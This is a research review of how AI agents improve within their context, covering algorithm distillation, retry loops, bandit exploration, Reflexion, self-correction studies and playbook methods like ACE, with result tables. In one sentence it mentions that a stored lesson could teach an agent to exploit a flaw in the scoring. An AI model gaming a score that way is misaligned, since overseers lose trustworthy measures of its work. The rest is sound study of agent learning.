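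Schmied and colleagues suggest that the training sets may have been too small and uniform. They also argue that a model trained to predict the next action from recorded data never learns the value of an action, so it may repeat a bad action simply because that action is in its context. They add that even when an agent succeeds in grid rooms, it's unclear how much it has learned to learn and how much it copies from its context.

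### Larger models

*Vintix* (2025) applied algorithm distillation to several kinds of robot and control tasks at once. It used artificial histories, made by mixing random noise into continuous actions such as joint movements. The model adapted well on its training tasks but only to a limited extent on new ones. OmniRL, another large project of the period, generated a vast number of artificial tasks. According to *ICR-RL* (2025), which presents a competing method, OmniRL works only in environments with discrete states and actions.

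The strongest results at scale come from Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026), who switched from algorithm distillation to DPT in *Vintix II*. They trained a 928-million-parameter model on about 710 million steps from 209 tasks in ten domains, including robot hands, simulated driving, and the heating and cooling of buildings. They held back another 46 tasks for testing. They scaled scores so that a random policy gets 0% and the demonstrator, the trained agent that supplied the examples, gets 100%.

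With up to 2,500 steps of expert demonstration in its context, the model scored between 78% and 102% on the new tasks in four of the ten domains. It also beat the first *Vintix* model by 63% on new robot-arm tasks, but by only 4% on variations of simulated walking and similar movements. Without demonstrations, it did about as well in eight of the ten domains.

A good score without demonstrations can come from learning across episodes or from what the model already learned in training. In four domains, the model performed close to the demonstrator's level on the training tasks from the first episode, which left little room for improvement in context. In most of the other domains, its return rose over successive episodes. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that such models use information well once they have it but are still weak at exploring to find it.

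### What limits the approach

Long episodes remain a problem even at this scale. Polubarov and colleagues' model has a context of 4,096 steps, enough for about 40 episodes of a robot-arm task but only about four episodes of 1,000 steps.

Generating the histories can also take a lot of training. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) notes that algorithm distillation can require thousands of separate training runs, and that the ability to learn in context is unstable. This ability can fade as training continues and the network comes to rely on what its weights contain. Artificial histories remove the need to record learners, but they still require a reasonably good policy for each training task.

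The third limit is the narrow range of tasks. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) still uses a 10-by-10 Dark Room as a test, with 80 goals for training and 20 for evaluation. In *One for All* (2026), models trained on one of four simulated robot tasks that involve placing or sliding objects carried over to others in that group, but not to pressing a button. The model of Polubarov and colleagues has separate input and output layers for each group of tasks that share the same observations and actions, so it cannot accept a task with a new format.

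## Language models given transcripts of their earlier attempts

The transformers in the previous section improved from their context because researchers had trained them on records of improvement. An ordinary language model has had no training aimed at this, but it is easy to put one in a loop:

1. The model reads the task and makes an attempt.
2. The environment, a checking program or another model scores the attempt.
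3. The surrounding program adds the attempt and its score to the context.
4. The model tries again with the longer context.

The results range from large gains to none at all. Much depends on which attempts the program keeps and how it presents the rewards.

### Keeping only the successes

Monea and colleagues ran this loop on five text classification tasks. In one of them, Banking77, the model reads a bank customer's query and picks one of 77 labels, such as "declined transfer". It is then told whether its answer was right, but not what the correct label was if it was wrong. Each episode is a single choice about a new query, so the model has to work out how the labels are used and can't succeed by repeating an old answer.

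Models hardly learned anything with the naive version of the loop, which keeps every attempt and its feedback. The failed attempts were the cause, since models learned well once the program left them out. One likely reason is that a failure carries little information. On Banking77, a wrong answer rules out only one of 77 labels. Most early attempts also fail, as Qwen2.5-7B began with an accuracy of 6.2% on that task.

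Monea and colleagues found two versions that worked. The first keeps only successes and doubles the sampling temperature, which makes the model's choices more random. The model learned, but its accuracy sometimes dropped suddenly before recovering. The second does not change the temperature. For each query, it randomly selects which past successes to include in the prompt, each with a probability of 10%. Different examples lead the model to different guesses, which is a form of exploration, and the prompts stay shorter. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.2% on Banking77. Across the five tasks, the two versions raised accuracy by about 29 to 74 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 29 to 68 for Qwen.

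Once the program has discarded the failures, the prompt contains only correct pairs of queries and labels, as in ordinary in-context learning from examples. The model still had to find those pairs by guessing, but it had less to infer from the reward because the program had already used it to remove the wrong guesses.

Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025), in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, applied the same filter to tasks with many steps. Their agent, built on GPT-4o mini, stored the transcript of every training task it completed successfully. At each step of a new task, it retrieved the six or ten stored examples that best matched its situation. It succeeded on more unseen tasks than an agent that had only a few examples supplied by people: 89% versus 73% in ALFWorld (a text simulation of household chores), 64% versus 55% in Wordcraft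 (a game about combining elements), and 79% versus 75% on database queries. The agent without its own transcripts needed two or three attempts per task, with the best one counted, to match these results.

Most of the gain came from the first quarter of the training tasks. In ALFWorld, 100 tasks were enough for 84%, and 3,500 raised this to 89%.

A successful transcript can still be a bad example, because it may include poor decisions that happened not to matter. Sarukkai and colleagues therefore scored each transcript τ by what happened when the agent used it:

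Q(τ) = Σᵢ oᵢ · fᵢ(τ) / Σᵢ fᵢ(τ)

Here fᵢ(τ) is the number of times the agent retrieved τ during task i, and oᵢ is 1 if that task succeeded and 0 if it failed. A transcript retrieved six times in a successful task and twice in a failed one scores 0.75. For each training task, the team kept only the successful transcript with the highest score. In ALFWorld and Wordcraft, a store built this way beat one built from the lowest-scoring successes, so performance depended on the content of the examples and not just their number.

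Chance also had a large effect on the quality of the stores, since early transcripts shape later ones and identical procedures gave quite different results. Sarukkai and colleagues therefore grew five stores in parallel and periodically replaced the worst with a copy of the best. Together with the scoring, this raised the success rate to 93% in ALFWorld and 82% on database queries.

### Putting the scores in the prompt

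In *Reward Is Enough* (ICLR 2026), Song and colleagues kept failed attempts as well as successful ones and wrote a numerical reward next to each past response. They alternated between prompting the model for a response unlike any earlier one and prompting it to use the earlier attempts to earn a higher reward. In a second version, the model chose between these two instructions.

One of the tasks Song and colleagues used was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 wrote the solutions and, under a separate prompt, scored each step by whether 24 could still be reached. After 50 attempts per problem, it had solved 90% of 100 problems at least once with the alternating instructions and 84% when it chose for itself. Independent attempts solved 49%, even though the researchers selected the best of these by checking them against the true answer.

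The table compares the alternating version with independent attempts and with two methods that use written feedback, Reflexion and Self-Refine. In Self-Refine, the model criticizes and revises its own answer. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions for high school students.

| Task and model | Scores in context | Self-Refine | Reflexion | Independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24, % solved (GPT-4.1) | 90 | 47 | 44 | 49 |
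| ScienceWorld, best return out of 100 (GPT-4.1 mini) | 88 | 83 | 74 | 75 |
| AIME, % solved (Qwen3-32B) | 46.7 | 43.3 | 33.3 | – |
| HMMT, % solved (Qwen3-32B) | 33.3 | 16.7 | 23.3 | – |
| AIME, % solved (Qwen3-32B, reasoning on) | 80.0 | 83.3 | 70.0 | – |
| HMMT, % solved (Qwen3-32B, reasoning on) | 60.0 | 56.7 | 60.0 | – |

The advantage nearly disappears when the model reasons at length before it answers. The 3.3-point gaps on AIME amount to one problem in thirty, so they are weak evidence either way.

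The method did well in the Game of 24 and in a creative writing task, with the model grading its own work in both. The model received no outside information about its answers, so the gains depended on it being better at judging answers than at producing them. Song and colleagues expect self-grading to have a lower ceiling than external rewards.

Another test was designed to show that a model can learn something it could not have known. GPT-4.1 mini received the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended and had to write their abstracts. Its reward was ROUGE-recall, the share of the real abstract's wording that appears in the model's version. The best of 1,024 independent attempts scored 0.44 and Reflexion scored 0.46, while the model with scores in its context reached 0.59 after 200 attempts. This suggests that the scores guided it towards the missing content. However, recall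 doesn't penalize extra words, so part of the rise could come from longer abstracts.

### Exploration in bandit tasks

An agent that learns from reward must sometimes try options that currently look worse. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models do this when choosing among five buttons. One button paid out with a probability of 0.6 and the others with 0.4, and the model usually had 100 presses.

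Given a plain prompt and a list of its past presses, GPT-4 often settled on one button early. In a longer test of 500 presses, it chose the best button only a handful of times in more than 60% of runs. More time can't fix such a run, because an agent can't discover that a button is the best without pressing it. A "greedy" program, which always picks the button with the highest average so far, has the same problem. In 48% of its 100-press runs, it never pressed the best button in the second half, compared with 2% for UCB, the algorithm that favours buttons it has little data on.

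Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried dozens of combinations of prompt and temperature with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The only one that worked gave GPT-4 a hint to explore, a request to reason step by step, and a summary of how often it had pressed each button and the average reward from each. When they replaced the summary with a raw list of presses and rewards, the share of runs in which GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the second half rose from 3% to 12%. GPT-4 could apparently use the statistics more reliably than it could compute them from a transcript.

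Those models are long out of date, and some newer ones do much better. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) gave models three options and a summary of average rewards, and measured regret on a scale from 0 (always choosing the best option) to 1 (always choosing the worst). When the options had meaningless names such as "f4tjo5", Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0.15 to 0.16, about the same as UCB. A third model, OLMo-3.1, scored between 0.29 and 0.47.

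Misleading names undid much of this. When the worst option was labelled "Highest" and the best "Lowest", Qwen3-32B's regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90, and Gemini's to between 0.17 and 0.27. Each option's reward was fixed in this test, so trying each one once would have been enough to find the best. The models also explored more when all the rewards were negative than when all were positive, although the gaps between options were the same. Austin and colleagues infer that models evaluate rewards relative to an expected scale learned from their training text.

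Studies from 2026 still find early commitment. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), models chose 50 times which of two other agents to delegate work to. In most runs they settled on one within the first few rounds, often the worse one. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports that a higher temperature mainly changes how the choices look, while the underlying strategy stays rigid. A higher temperature did help in Monea and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because their program discarded the random guesses that failed.

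In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025), reasoning substantially reduced language models' regret on a task with four options whose rewards changed over time, though people still did best. Explicit instructions can also reduce regret. In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025), a language model told to carry out the steps of posterior sampling had lower regret than the standard algorithm over 100 rounds with five options.

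*Explore or Confirm?* (2026) tested how models use a limited number of noisy measurements before making a final choice. GPT-6.1 Sol used 44% of its measurements to re-test options. It lost 0.93 points through poor exploration and only 0.16 through a poor final choice. But all five models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so the result is weak evidence of how they would perform with more reasoning.

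*RoboQuest* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol failed at physical search tasks mostly because they explored and made decisions poorly, and less often because they mishandled an object. This finding concerns search within one episode, but an agent that leaves places unsearched also has less information to pass on to the next. Ordinary training may make agents explore less. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), agents explored an environment freely before receiving a task. Qwen3-4B covered 28.5% of the checkpoints before reinforcement learning on tasks and 18.8% afterward. Researchers have also trained models on rewards summed over several episodes, which rewards early exploration that helps in later ones.

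### Long contexts and copied mistakes

Keeping every transcript gets expensive. If each attempt takes 500 tokens, the fiftieth prompt contains 24,500 tokens of history, and the model has processed 612,500 tokens of history across all fifty attempts. The number of tokens processed grows roughly with the square of the number of attempts, although providers can reduce the cost by reusing earlier computation. When Song and colleagues compared methods at equal dollar cost on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, theirs still performed best.

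Performance also fell when Song and colleagues shortened the history to the last three attempts. On AIME, Qwen3-32B solved 40.0% of problems with a context of 8,000 tokens and 46.7% with 32,000.

A model that reads its old attempts also tends to repeat them, including the bad ones. Kwon and colleagues measured this with Qwen3.5-9B on programming tasks. Without any history, 16.3% of its programs matched one of ten earlier programs, compared with 34.3% after it had seen those ten without their scores. The rate of reproducing the worst of the ten rose from 0.7% to 3.1%, while the rate for the best rose only from 1.1% to 1.8%.

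Discarding failures avoids some of this but loses information. Sarukkai and colleagues discarded them because a failed transcript usually mixes good and bad steps, and the agent would have to tell them apart to learn from either. Monea and colleagues suggest that models may need to reason explicitly about a mistake to benefit from it, which is the idea behind written reflections.

### Reward or imitation

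A model in this loop might improve because it learns from the rewards or because it imitates its past outputs. Kwon and colleagues ran a test that separates these explanations, in which they kept the attempts fixed and altered the scores for six models. A model that learns from reward should do best with true scores and worst with flipped ones, while the scores should make no difference to a model that only imitates.

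Stored attempts with true scores rarely gave the best results. In 213 of the 360 combinations of task and model, the stored attempts did not help even with true scores. In another 133, they helped, but random or flipped scores worked at least as well. When memory built up from episode to episode, the scores mattered as little in ScienceWorld as in programming. Prompting the model to explore or reason about the rewards did not change this.

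The scores slightly affected which programs Qwen3.5-9B copied. With true scores attached, it reproduced the best program in 3.0% of its samples and the worst in 2.5%, whereas without scores it reproduced the worst more often.

Song and colleagues reported the opposite result, that performance drops without rewards, but their controls don't isolate the effect of the scores. One control set every reward to zero, which falsely implied that all the model's attempts were worthless. Another removed the rewards but also told the model only to produce something different. Neither used plausible but wrong scores. They also examined Qwen3-32B's attention heads, which control how strongly each part of the input influences the output. When they randomly assigned high and low scores to past responses, 597 of 2,048 heads responded to the scores, compared with about 102 expected by chance. The scores therefore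 affect the model's attention, but this doesn't establish that the model uses them to write better answers.

Imitation can't explain success in some tasks. For example, a model can't match UCB on options with meaningless names unless it uses the rewards. Monea and colleagues similarly replaced the label names in their tasks with arbitrary numbers. On a task with 150 labels, Llama's accuracy rose from 0.8% to 27.6%, but it didn't improve at all without rewards. The program had filtered out the failures in that experiment, so the model may only have imitated correct examples. In a better test, the model saw random selections of both successes and failures, with the original label names. It still learned somewhat with true feedback, but hardly at all when the feedback was missing or inverted.

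These results are compatible if how much a model uses reward depends on the task. In a bandit or a labelling task, the model's past answers don't show which ones were right, so it has to rely on the feedback. In programming, the model can roughly recognize a good answer without feedback, and seeing earlier attempts may help whatever their scores. One test would be to rerun the Game of 24 and the abstract-writing task with the scores shuffled among the stored attempts, preferably on models larger than those Kwon and colleagues used.

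## Verbal reflections on failed attempts

A written reflection gives an agent a diagnosis of a failed attempt and some advice in a few sentences, so the agent doesn't have to work out what went wrong by rereading the transcript. The best-known method that uses such reflections is Reflexion (Shinn et al., 2023).

### How Reflexion works

Reflexion has three components, each of which can be a language model:

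- The actor attempts the task.
- The evaluator scores the finished attempt. Depending on the task, it compares the answer with the correct one, applies a hand-written rule, runs tests or asks a language model for a verdict.
- The self-reflection model reads the transcript, the score and any earlier reflections, and writes a new reflection.

The actor then starts again with the stored reflections in its context. The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the attempts run out. Shinn and colleagues kept the last three reflections for household tasks and question answering, but only one for programming.

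One of their examples comes from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It searches the drawers, then finds a mug on desk 1, next to a desk lamp. It takes the mug to desk 2, which has no lamp, and tries twice to use the lamp there. Nothing happens, and the attempt fails.

In its reflection, the agent writes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It notes that the lamp was on desk 1 and plans to go there first next time. On the second attempt, it goes straight to desk 1, picks up the mug, turns on the lamp and succeeds.

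The diagnosis is partly wrong. The order of the two objects did not matter, and the agent took the mug first again in the successful attempt. The agent's mistake was trying to use the lamp at the wrong desk. The useful part of the reflection was probably the lamp's location, which was also in the transcript.

### The original results

Shinn and colleagues ran 134 ALFWorld tasks with GPT-3 as the actor. In the version with a hand-written evaluator, an attempt failed if the agent kept repeating an action that got the same response, or if it took more than 30 actions. The baseline agent retried under the same conditions but wrote no reflections. The agent that wrote reflections solved 130 of the 134 tasks over 12 consecutive attempts. The baseline stopped improving between the sixth and seventh attempts and ended about 22 percentage points lower. Both agents could retry, so extra attempts alone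 don't explain the gap.

HotPotQA contains questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. On 100 of these, Reflexion raised accuracy by 12 to 25 points across three models, whether the agent had to search for the articles or received them. GPT-4 with search went from 39% to 51%. The baselines never solved a question they had failed on the first attempt. Shinn and colleagues also found that an agent given the transcript of its last attempt scored 8 points higher when it wrote a reflection as well.

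For programming, the agent wrote up to six tests of its own and ran its program on them. The benchmark's official tests served only for the final score. The most famous result is 91% on HumanEval, a set of short Python functions, but the other benchmarks were more mixed:

| Benchmark | GPT-4, one attempt (%) | Reflexion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1 | 91.0 |
| HumanEval, 50 hardest problems in Rust | 60.0 | 68.0 |
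| MBPP, Python | 80.1 | 77.1 |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9 | 75.4 |
| LeetCode Hard, Python | 7.5 | 15.0 |

The LeetCode set has 40 problems, so the score doubled from three solved problems to six. On the Python version of MBPP, another set of short programming problems, Reflexion did worse than a single attempt because the agent's own tests were too weak. The agent stopped as soon as a program passed all of them, but 16.3% of the programs that passed were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

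Shinn and colleagues also removed one component at a time on the 50 Rust problems. Without reflections, the score stayed at the 60% baseline. It fell to 52% without tests, because the agent couldn't tell which programs were already correct and broke some of them. With both components, it reached 68%. Each 8-point difference is four problems, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

StarChat-beta, a weak model, scored 26% on HumanEval with or without Reflexion. Reflexion also failed on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, where Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts because the agent was not improving or writing useful reflections. They concluded that the method does poorly on tasks that need highly varied exploration.

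### What "reinforcement" means here

Shinn and colleagues call their method, Reflexion, "verbal reinforcement learning". They define the agent's policy as a language model plus a memory, and only the memory changes. They compare a reflection to a "semantic" gradient because it gives the agent a direction for improvement. This is an analogy, since Reflexion computes no gradient and has no rule for how strongly a lesson should change behaviour.

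The larger difference is in credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions caused a result. Algorithms that train weights from reward typically make actions more likely when high returns followed them. They average over many episodes, so coincidences tend to cancel out. Reflexion usually has only a single failed attempt and a verdict of "fail", so the self-reflection model has to identify the decisive mistake by reading the transcript, and the method does not check whether it is right.

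Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no formal guarantee of success and can get stuck on a poor strategy. But it needs no training, its advice can be much more specific than a numerical reward, and people can read that advice before the agent acts on it.

### Self-correction without outside feedback

The main objection to these results is that they depend on a reliable signal of failure. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped once they matched. In the other, which they call intrinsic self-correction, the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer.

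| Model | Benchmark | First answer (%) | Stopping when correct (%) | Model decides (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotPotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | HotPotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

GSM8K consists of grade-school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA of multiple-choice questions with five options each. Every score rose when the program had access to the right answers and fell when it did not. With access, the program stopped revising an answer once it was correct, so revision could correct errors but never introduce them. On CommonSenseQA, this stopping rule alone could produce most of the gain. If GPT-3.5 had replaced each wrong answer with a random untried option, and guessed once more if that was also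 wrong, its expected score would have been 87.9%.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge their own reasoning. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 usually kept its answer, but when it changed it, it was more likely to make a correct answer wrong than to fix a wrong one. Different review prompts also lowered accuracy.

The objection applies most strongly to Reflexion's HotPotQA experiments, where the evaluator knew the correct answers. It applies less to the programming experiments, where the model wrote the tests but a computer ran them, so the feedback was partly external. An agent can also learn from its surroundings that an action has failed or that a purchase was rejected, and using such feedback is legitimate. Huang and colleagues recommend external feedback where it is available, and Shinn and colleagues' result without tests supports that recommendation.

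### When a second look helps

Later work disputes how general the finding is. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) takes the opposite position in its title. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that the answer may depend on the task. Huang and colleagues had noted that models are better at recognizing an inappropriate response than a flaw in their reasoning.

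The broadest test comes from Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, who had 29 open models revise their answers without feedback. Accuracy fell for 20 of the 28 models tested on yes/no reading questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. Some of the others improved greatly. Zhang explains the variation with a simple equation:

change in accuracy = (1 − A) · R − A · H

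Revision raises accuracy only if A, the accuracy of the first answers, is below R / (R + H), where R is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes and H is the share of correct answers that it makes wrong. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B fixed 35.0% of its wrong answers and made 19.1% of its correct ones wrong, which gives a threshold of about 65%. Its first answers were only 17.4% accurate, so revision raised its accuracy by 25.5 points. A model with the same two rates and a starting accuracy of 80% would have lost about 8 points.

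An initial score of 17.4% is very low for this model on school maths, so the second pass may have supplied reasoning that the first had skipped. Huang and colleagues found a similar problem in a Self-Refine task that required the model to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The original prompt did not clearly require all of them, and self-correction raised coverage from 44% to 67%. With a clearer initial prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

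Stronger models don't necessarily benefit more from revision. They have more correct answers that revision could make wrong, and their remaining errors may be harder to fix. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a study by Li that found weaker models corrected their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones.

### Reflecting or simply trying again

Even with a reliable signal of failure, reflection is only worthwhile if it helps more than another attempt without it. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared reflection with sampling several independent answers and keeping the most common one, using the same number of generated tokens for each. It tested models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on maths problems, without telling them whether their answers were correct.

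The smallest model judged all its answers correct, so Reflexion never triggered a reflection. Mirzaei therefore also ran a version that forced three rounds of reflection. With the 7-billion-parameter model, this version and Self-Refine scored 3.6 to 10.1 points below the majority vote. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) reports similar results for small programming models. Reflection made these models less likely to repeat their failed program, but the largest model only matched the results of fresh attempts while using 2.5 times as many output tokens.

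With the newer models in *VRL-Bench*, Reflexion beat plain retrying in four of six combinations of model and environment. Its largest gain came on WebShop, where it had shown no benefit in the original experiment.

*VRL-Bench* also repeated the ALFWorld and HotPotQA experiments with GPT-4o mini. The model still wrote reflections after its failures, but the program varied how often the agent saw them. On ALFWorld, the agent solved 76.1% of tasks within six attempts when it always saw its reflections and 74.6% when it never did. The agent solved 81.3% when the program withheld them before a random quarter of attempts. It solved 15 tasks only when it always saw its reflections, and 13 others only when it never did. A reflection apparently commits the agent to one explanation, which helps if the explanation is good but otherwise prevents the agent from finding another solution by chance.

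After five attempts on HotPotQA, the agent had answered 49% of questions correctly with reflections and 50% without memory. The agent without memory had started at 36%, so retrying alone gave it 14 more correct answers, whereas Shinn and colleagues' baselines had gained none. The studies used different models and settings, but this difference suggests that the gains Shinn and colleagues reported from reflection depended partly on an unusually weak baseline.

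### How accurate the reflections are

*Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examined old logs of Reflexion runs with GPT-3.5. The agent had written at least one reflection in 50 ALFWorld tasks, and in 16 of these, at least half of the later reflections were near copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 reflections in those 16 tasks named the object the agent was supposed to handle. In one task, the instructions at every reset told the agent to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave.

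Reflections can also be too generic to help. In the repetitive WebShop logs, 56% of the reflections described a symptom, such as clicking the wrong item, without identifying which requirement the item failed to meet. Dixit and colleagues attribute this to feedback that reports only success or failure. Researchers can at least prompt for more detail. For a maze task, *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) uses a Reflexion prompt that requires the specific cause of failure, with coordinates, and forbids repeating earlier lessons.

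The evidence that false reflections cause failures is weaker. When Dixit and colleagues erased the memory before every attempt, the agent solved two of the 16 tasks on the first attempt, while the original agent had needed seven attempts for one and eight for the other. The agent without memory did not solve any of the other 14 tasks in ten attempts. But according to their listed solving times, the original agent had solved ten of those 14 within ten attempts, despite its flawed reflections. Their summary contradicts these times by counting none of the 16 tasks as solved, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

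Naming the right object was also not enough. GPT-4o mini named it in all 142 of its reflections but solved only two of the 16 tasks. In one task, it wrote its reflections as numbered plans and then tried lines from those plans as actions for nine attempts in a row.

*BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy more directly, using 1,821 recorded episodes from six kinds of task. AI systems and human experts had annotated where each episode went wrong and why. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B nearly always detected that something had gone wrong, but they also identified both the location and the cause correctly in fewer than 30% of episodes. They failed most often at identifying the cause.

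Another part of the benchmark tested whether agents would repeat a kind of mistake they had seen before. For errors confined to a single step, agents avoided the mistake 48.5% of the time after a fully correct reflection and 37.3% otherwise. The published group sizes imply a rate of about 21% when the reflection located the mistake correctly but got its cause wrong. This gap fits the idea that a confident, wrong explanation can do harm, though some of it may reflect the mix of tasks.

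An agent may also repeat an error after reflecting on it. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) tested this on an open-ended task. Reflection raised the pass rate, but most revisions failed in the same way as the original, and models marketed for reasoning did no better than others. Some researchers train models to reflect more effectively. *Agent-Reflex* (2026), for example, uses records of failures and recoveries.

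### Specific feedback and current models

*DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides the most favourable recent evidence. They asked 12 GPT, Claude and Gemini models to write programs for 81 optimization problems, using a prescribed method that splits a large problem into smaller ones. A program had to run within a minute, use the prescribed method and come within 1% of the best possible result. GPT-6 Astra judged from the code whether the program used that method.

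The models succeeded on 853 of 972 first attempts, which left 119 failures. A second attempt after a reflection fixed 94 of these, compared with 67 for a fresh attempt. With up to ten attempts, reflection fixed 117 and fresh attempts fixed 110, so reflection mainly helped the models succeed sooner.

The benefit of reflection depended on what the feedback contained. After a reflection, the next attempt succeeded in 41 of 44 cases when the judge had rejected the method and explained why, but in 25 of 64 when the feedback was only that the result was not good enough. In one problem about cutting stock material, Claude Sonnet 5 found the best solution but claimed without proof that it was optimal. It repeated this unproven claim in all ten independent attempts, but with a reflection it added the proof on its second attempt.

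Much of the advantage came from this one model and this one rule. If Cheng and colleagues had accepted unproved claims of optimality, reflection's lead after two attempts would have shrunk from 27 successes to 8. The reflecting agents also received their previous program, and their diagnosis drew on the judge's explanation, while the fresh attempts had neither. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of writing a reflection from the effect of this extra information. Giving the next attempt the old program and the judge's explanation without a reflection would test whether writing one helps.

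## Experience banks and playbooks carried across tasks

Reflexion's notes help an agent retry the task it has just failed, but they are of little use on a different task. For example, the note about the lamp on desk 1 is true of only one simulated room. A lesson for other rooms would have to be more general, such as "take the object to wherever the lamp is." Experience banks and playbooks hold such general lessons, which the agent consults on tasks it has never attempted.

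Sharing experience across tasks helps more when the tasks are similar. *MemRL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had a shared experience bank with a version that could draw only on earlier attempts at the same task, as in Reflexion. Both versions went through the tasks ten times. The shared bank raised the share of tasks solved at least once from 71.4% to 80.4% for operating-system tasks and from 93.0% to 98.1% in ALFWorld. It made almost no difference on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields (60.6%, compared with 61.0%). Its questions have little in common, so a lesson from one rarely applies to another.

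### Where a lesson can fail

A lesson has to pass through four stages before it can improve a later attempt:

1. Writing: a language model turns an episode into a lesson. The lesson may be false, or true only of that episode.
2. Curating: the system merges the new lesson with the old ones. A careless rewrite can delete useful detail, while a store that only grows can fill the context window.
3. Retrieving: the system selects entries for the new task, usually those from the most similar tasks. A stored plan can match the instructions closely and still fail several steps in.
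4. Using: the model has to act on what it reads. As Zhao and colleagues found with ReasoningBank, an agent may do just as well with irrelevant text in place of its lessons.

*Learn2Play Bench* contains clear examples of two of these failures, writing a bad lesson and making poor use of a good one. In a game about making gems, an agent tried to fuse two gems once and failed. Its prompt for the fifth episode then banned all fusions of second- and third-tier gems, including one that would have worked. It scored 83 in that episode, when 791 was possible. In another game, an agent correctly recorded which guests at a haunted inn could not safely have which rooms. But it then assigned rooms one guest at a time without planning ahead, and left no safe room for the last guest. A lesson can also be harmful even when it works as intended, for example if it teaches the agent to exploit a flaw in the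 scoring.

### Agentic Context Engineering

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) focuses on curating stored knowledge and describes two ways repeated revision destroys it. One is "brevity bias", a drift towards short, generic instructions. In work on software testing that the paper cites, an optimizer kept producing nearly the same advice, which was to write tests that check whether the code behaves as expected.

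"Context collapse" is more sudden, and can happen when a language model rewrites the entire store after every task. In one run, the store had grown to 18,282 tokens after 60 steps, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the store to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no store.

Their method, ACE, avoids full rewrites. Its playbook is a list of separate entries, each with an identifier, a short piece of advice, and counts of how often the entry helped or did harm. An update has four steps:

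1. The generator attempts a task with the playbook in its context and marks the entries that helped or misled it.
2. The reflector reads the attempt and its outcome and extracts lessons, which it can refine over several rounds.
3. The curator turns these lessons into a few new or corrected entries.
4. Ordinary program code, not a language model, merges the entries into the playbook. It also removes near-duplicates, either after every update or only when the playbook no longer fits in the context window.

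The rest of the playbook stays unchanged. The experiments used the same model for all three roles, so the playbook could not transfer knowledge from a stronger model to a weaker one.

The reflector sometimes had ground-truth labels (the correct answers). Otherwise it had only what the agent could observe, such as whether its code had run. Zhang, Hu and colleagues built some playbooks on training tasks before the test and updated others during the test, after each answer.

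ACE was tested with DeepSeek-V3.1 on three benchmarks. In AppWorld, an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email, and its score is the average of four completion rates. In FiNER, the model labels items in financial documents with one of 139 categories, and in Formula it does financial calculations.

| Method | Store built | Labels | AppWorld | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
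| No store | – | – | 42.4 | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| GEPA | before the test | yes | 46.4 | 73.5 | 71.5 |
| ACE | before the test | yes | 59.4 | 78.3 | 85.5 |
| ACE | before the test | no | 57.2 | 71.1 | 83.0 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | during the test | yes | – | 74.2 | 69.5 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | during the test | no | 51.9 | 68.3 | 62.5 |
| ACE | during the test | yes | – | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| ACE | during the test | no | 56.1 | 67.3 | 78.5 |

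GEPA searches over whole prompts, and Dynamic Cheatsheet is the method whose store collapsed in the example above. ACE's best-known result during the test on AppWorld is 59.5, 7.6 points above Dynamic Cheatsheet, but that version started with a playbook built on the training tasks. Without that playbook, ACE scored 56.1, a lead of 4.2 points.

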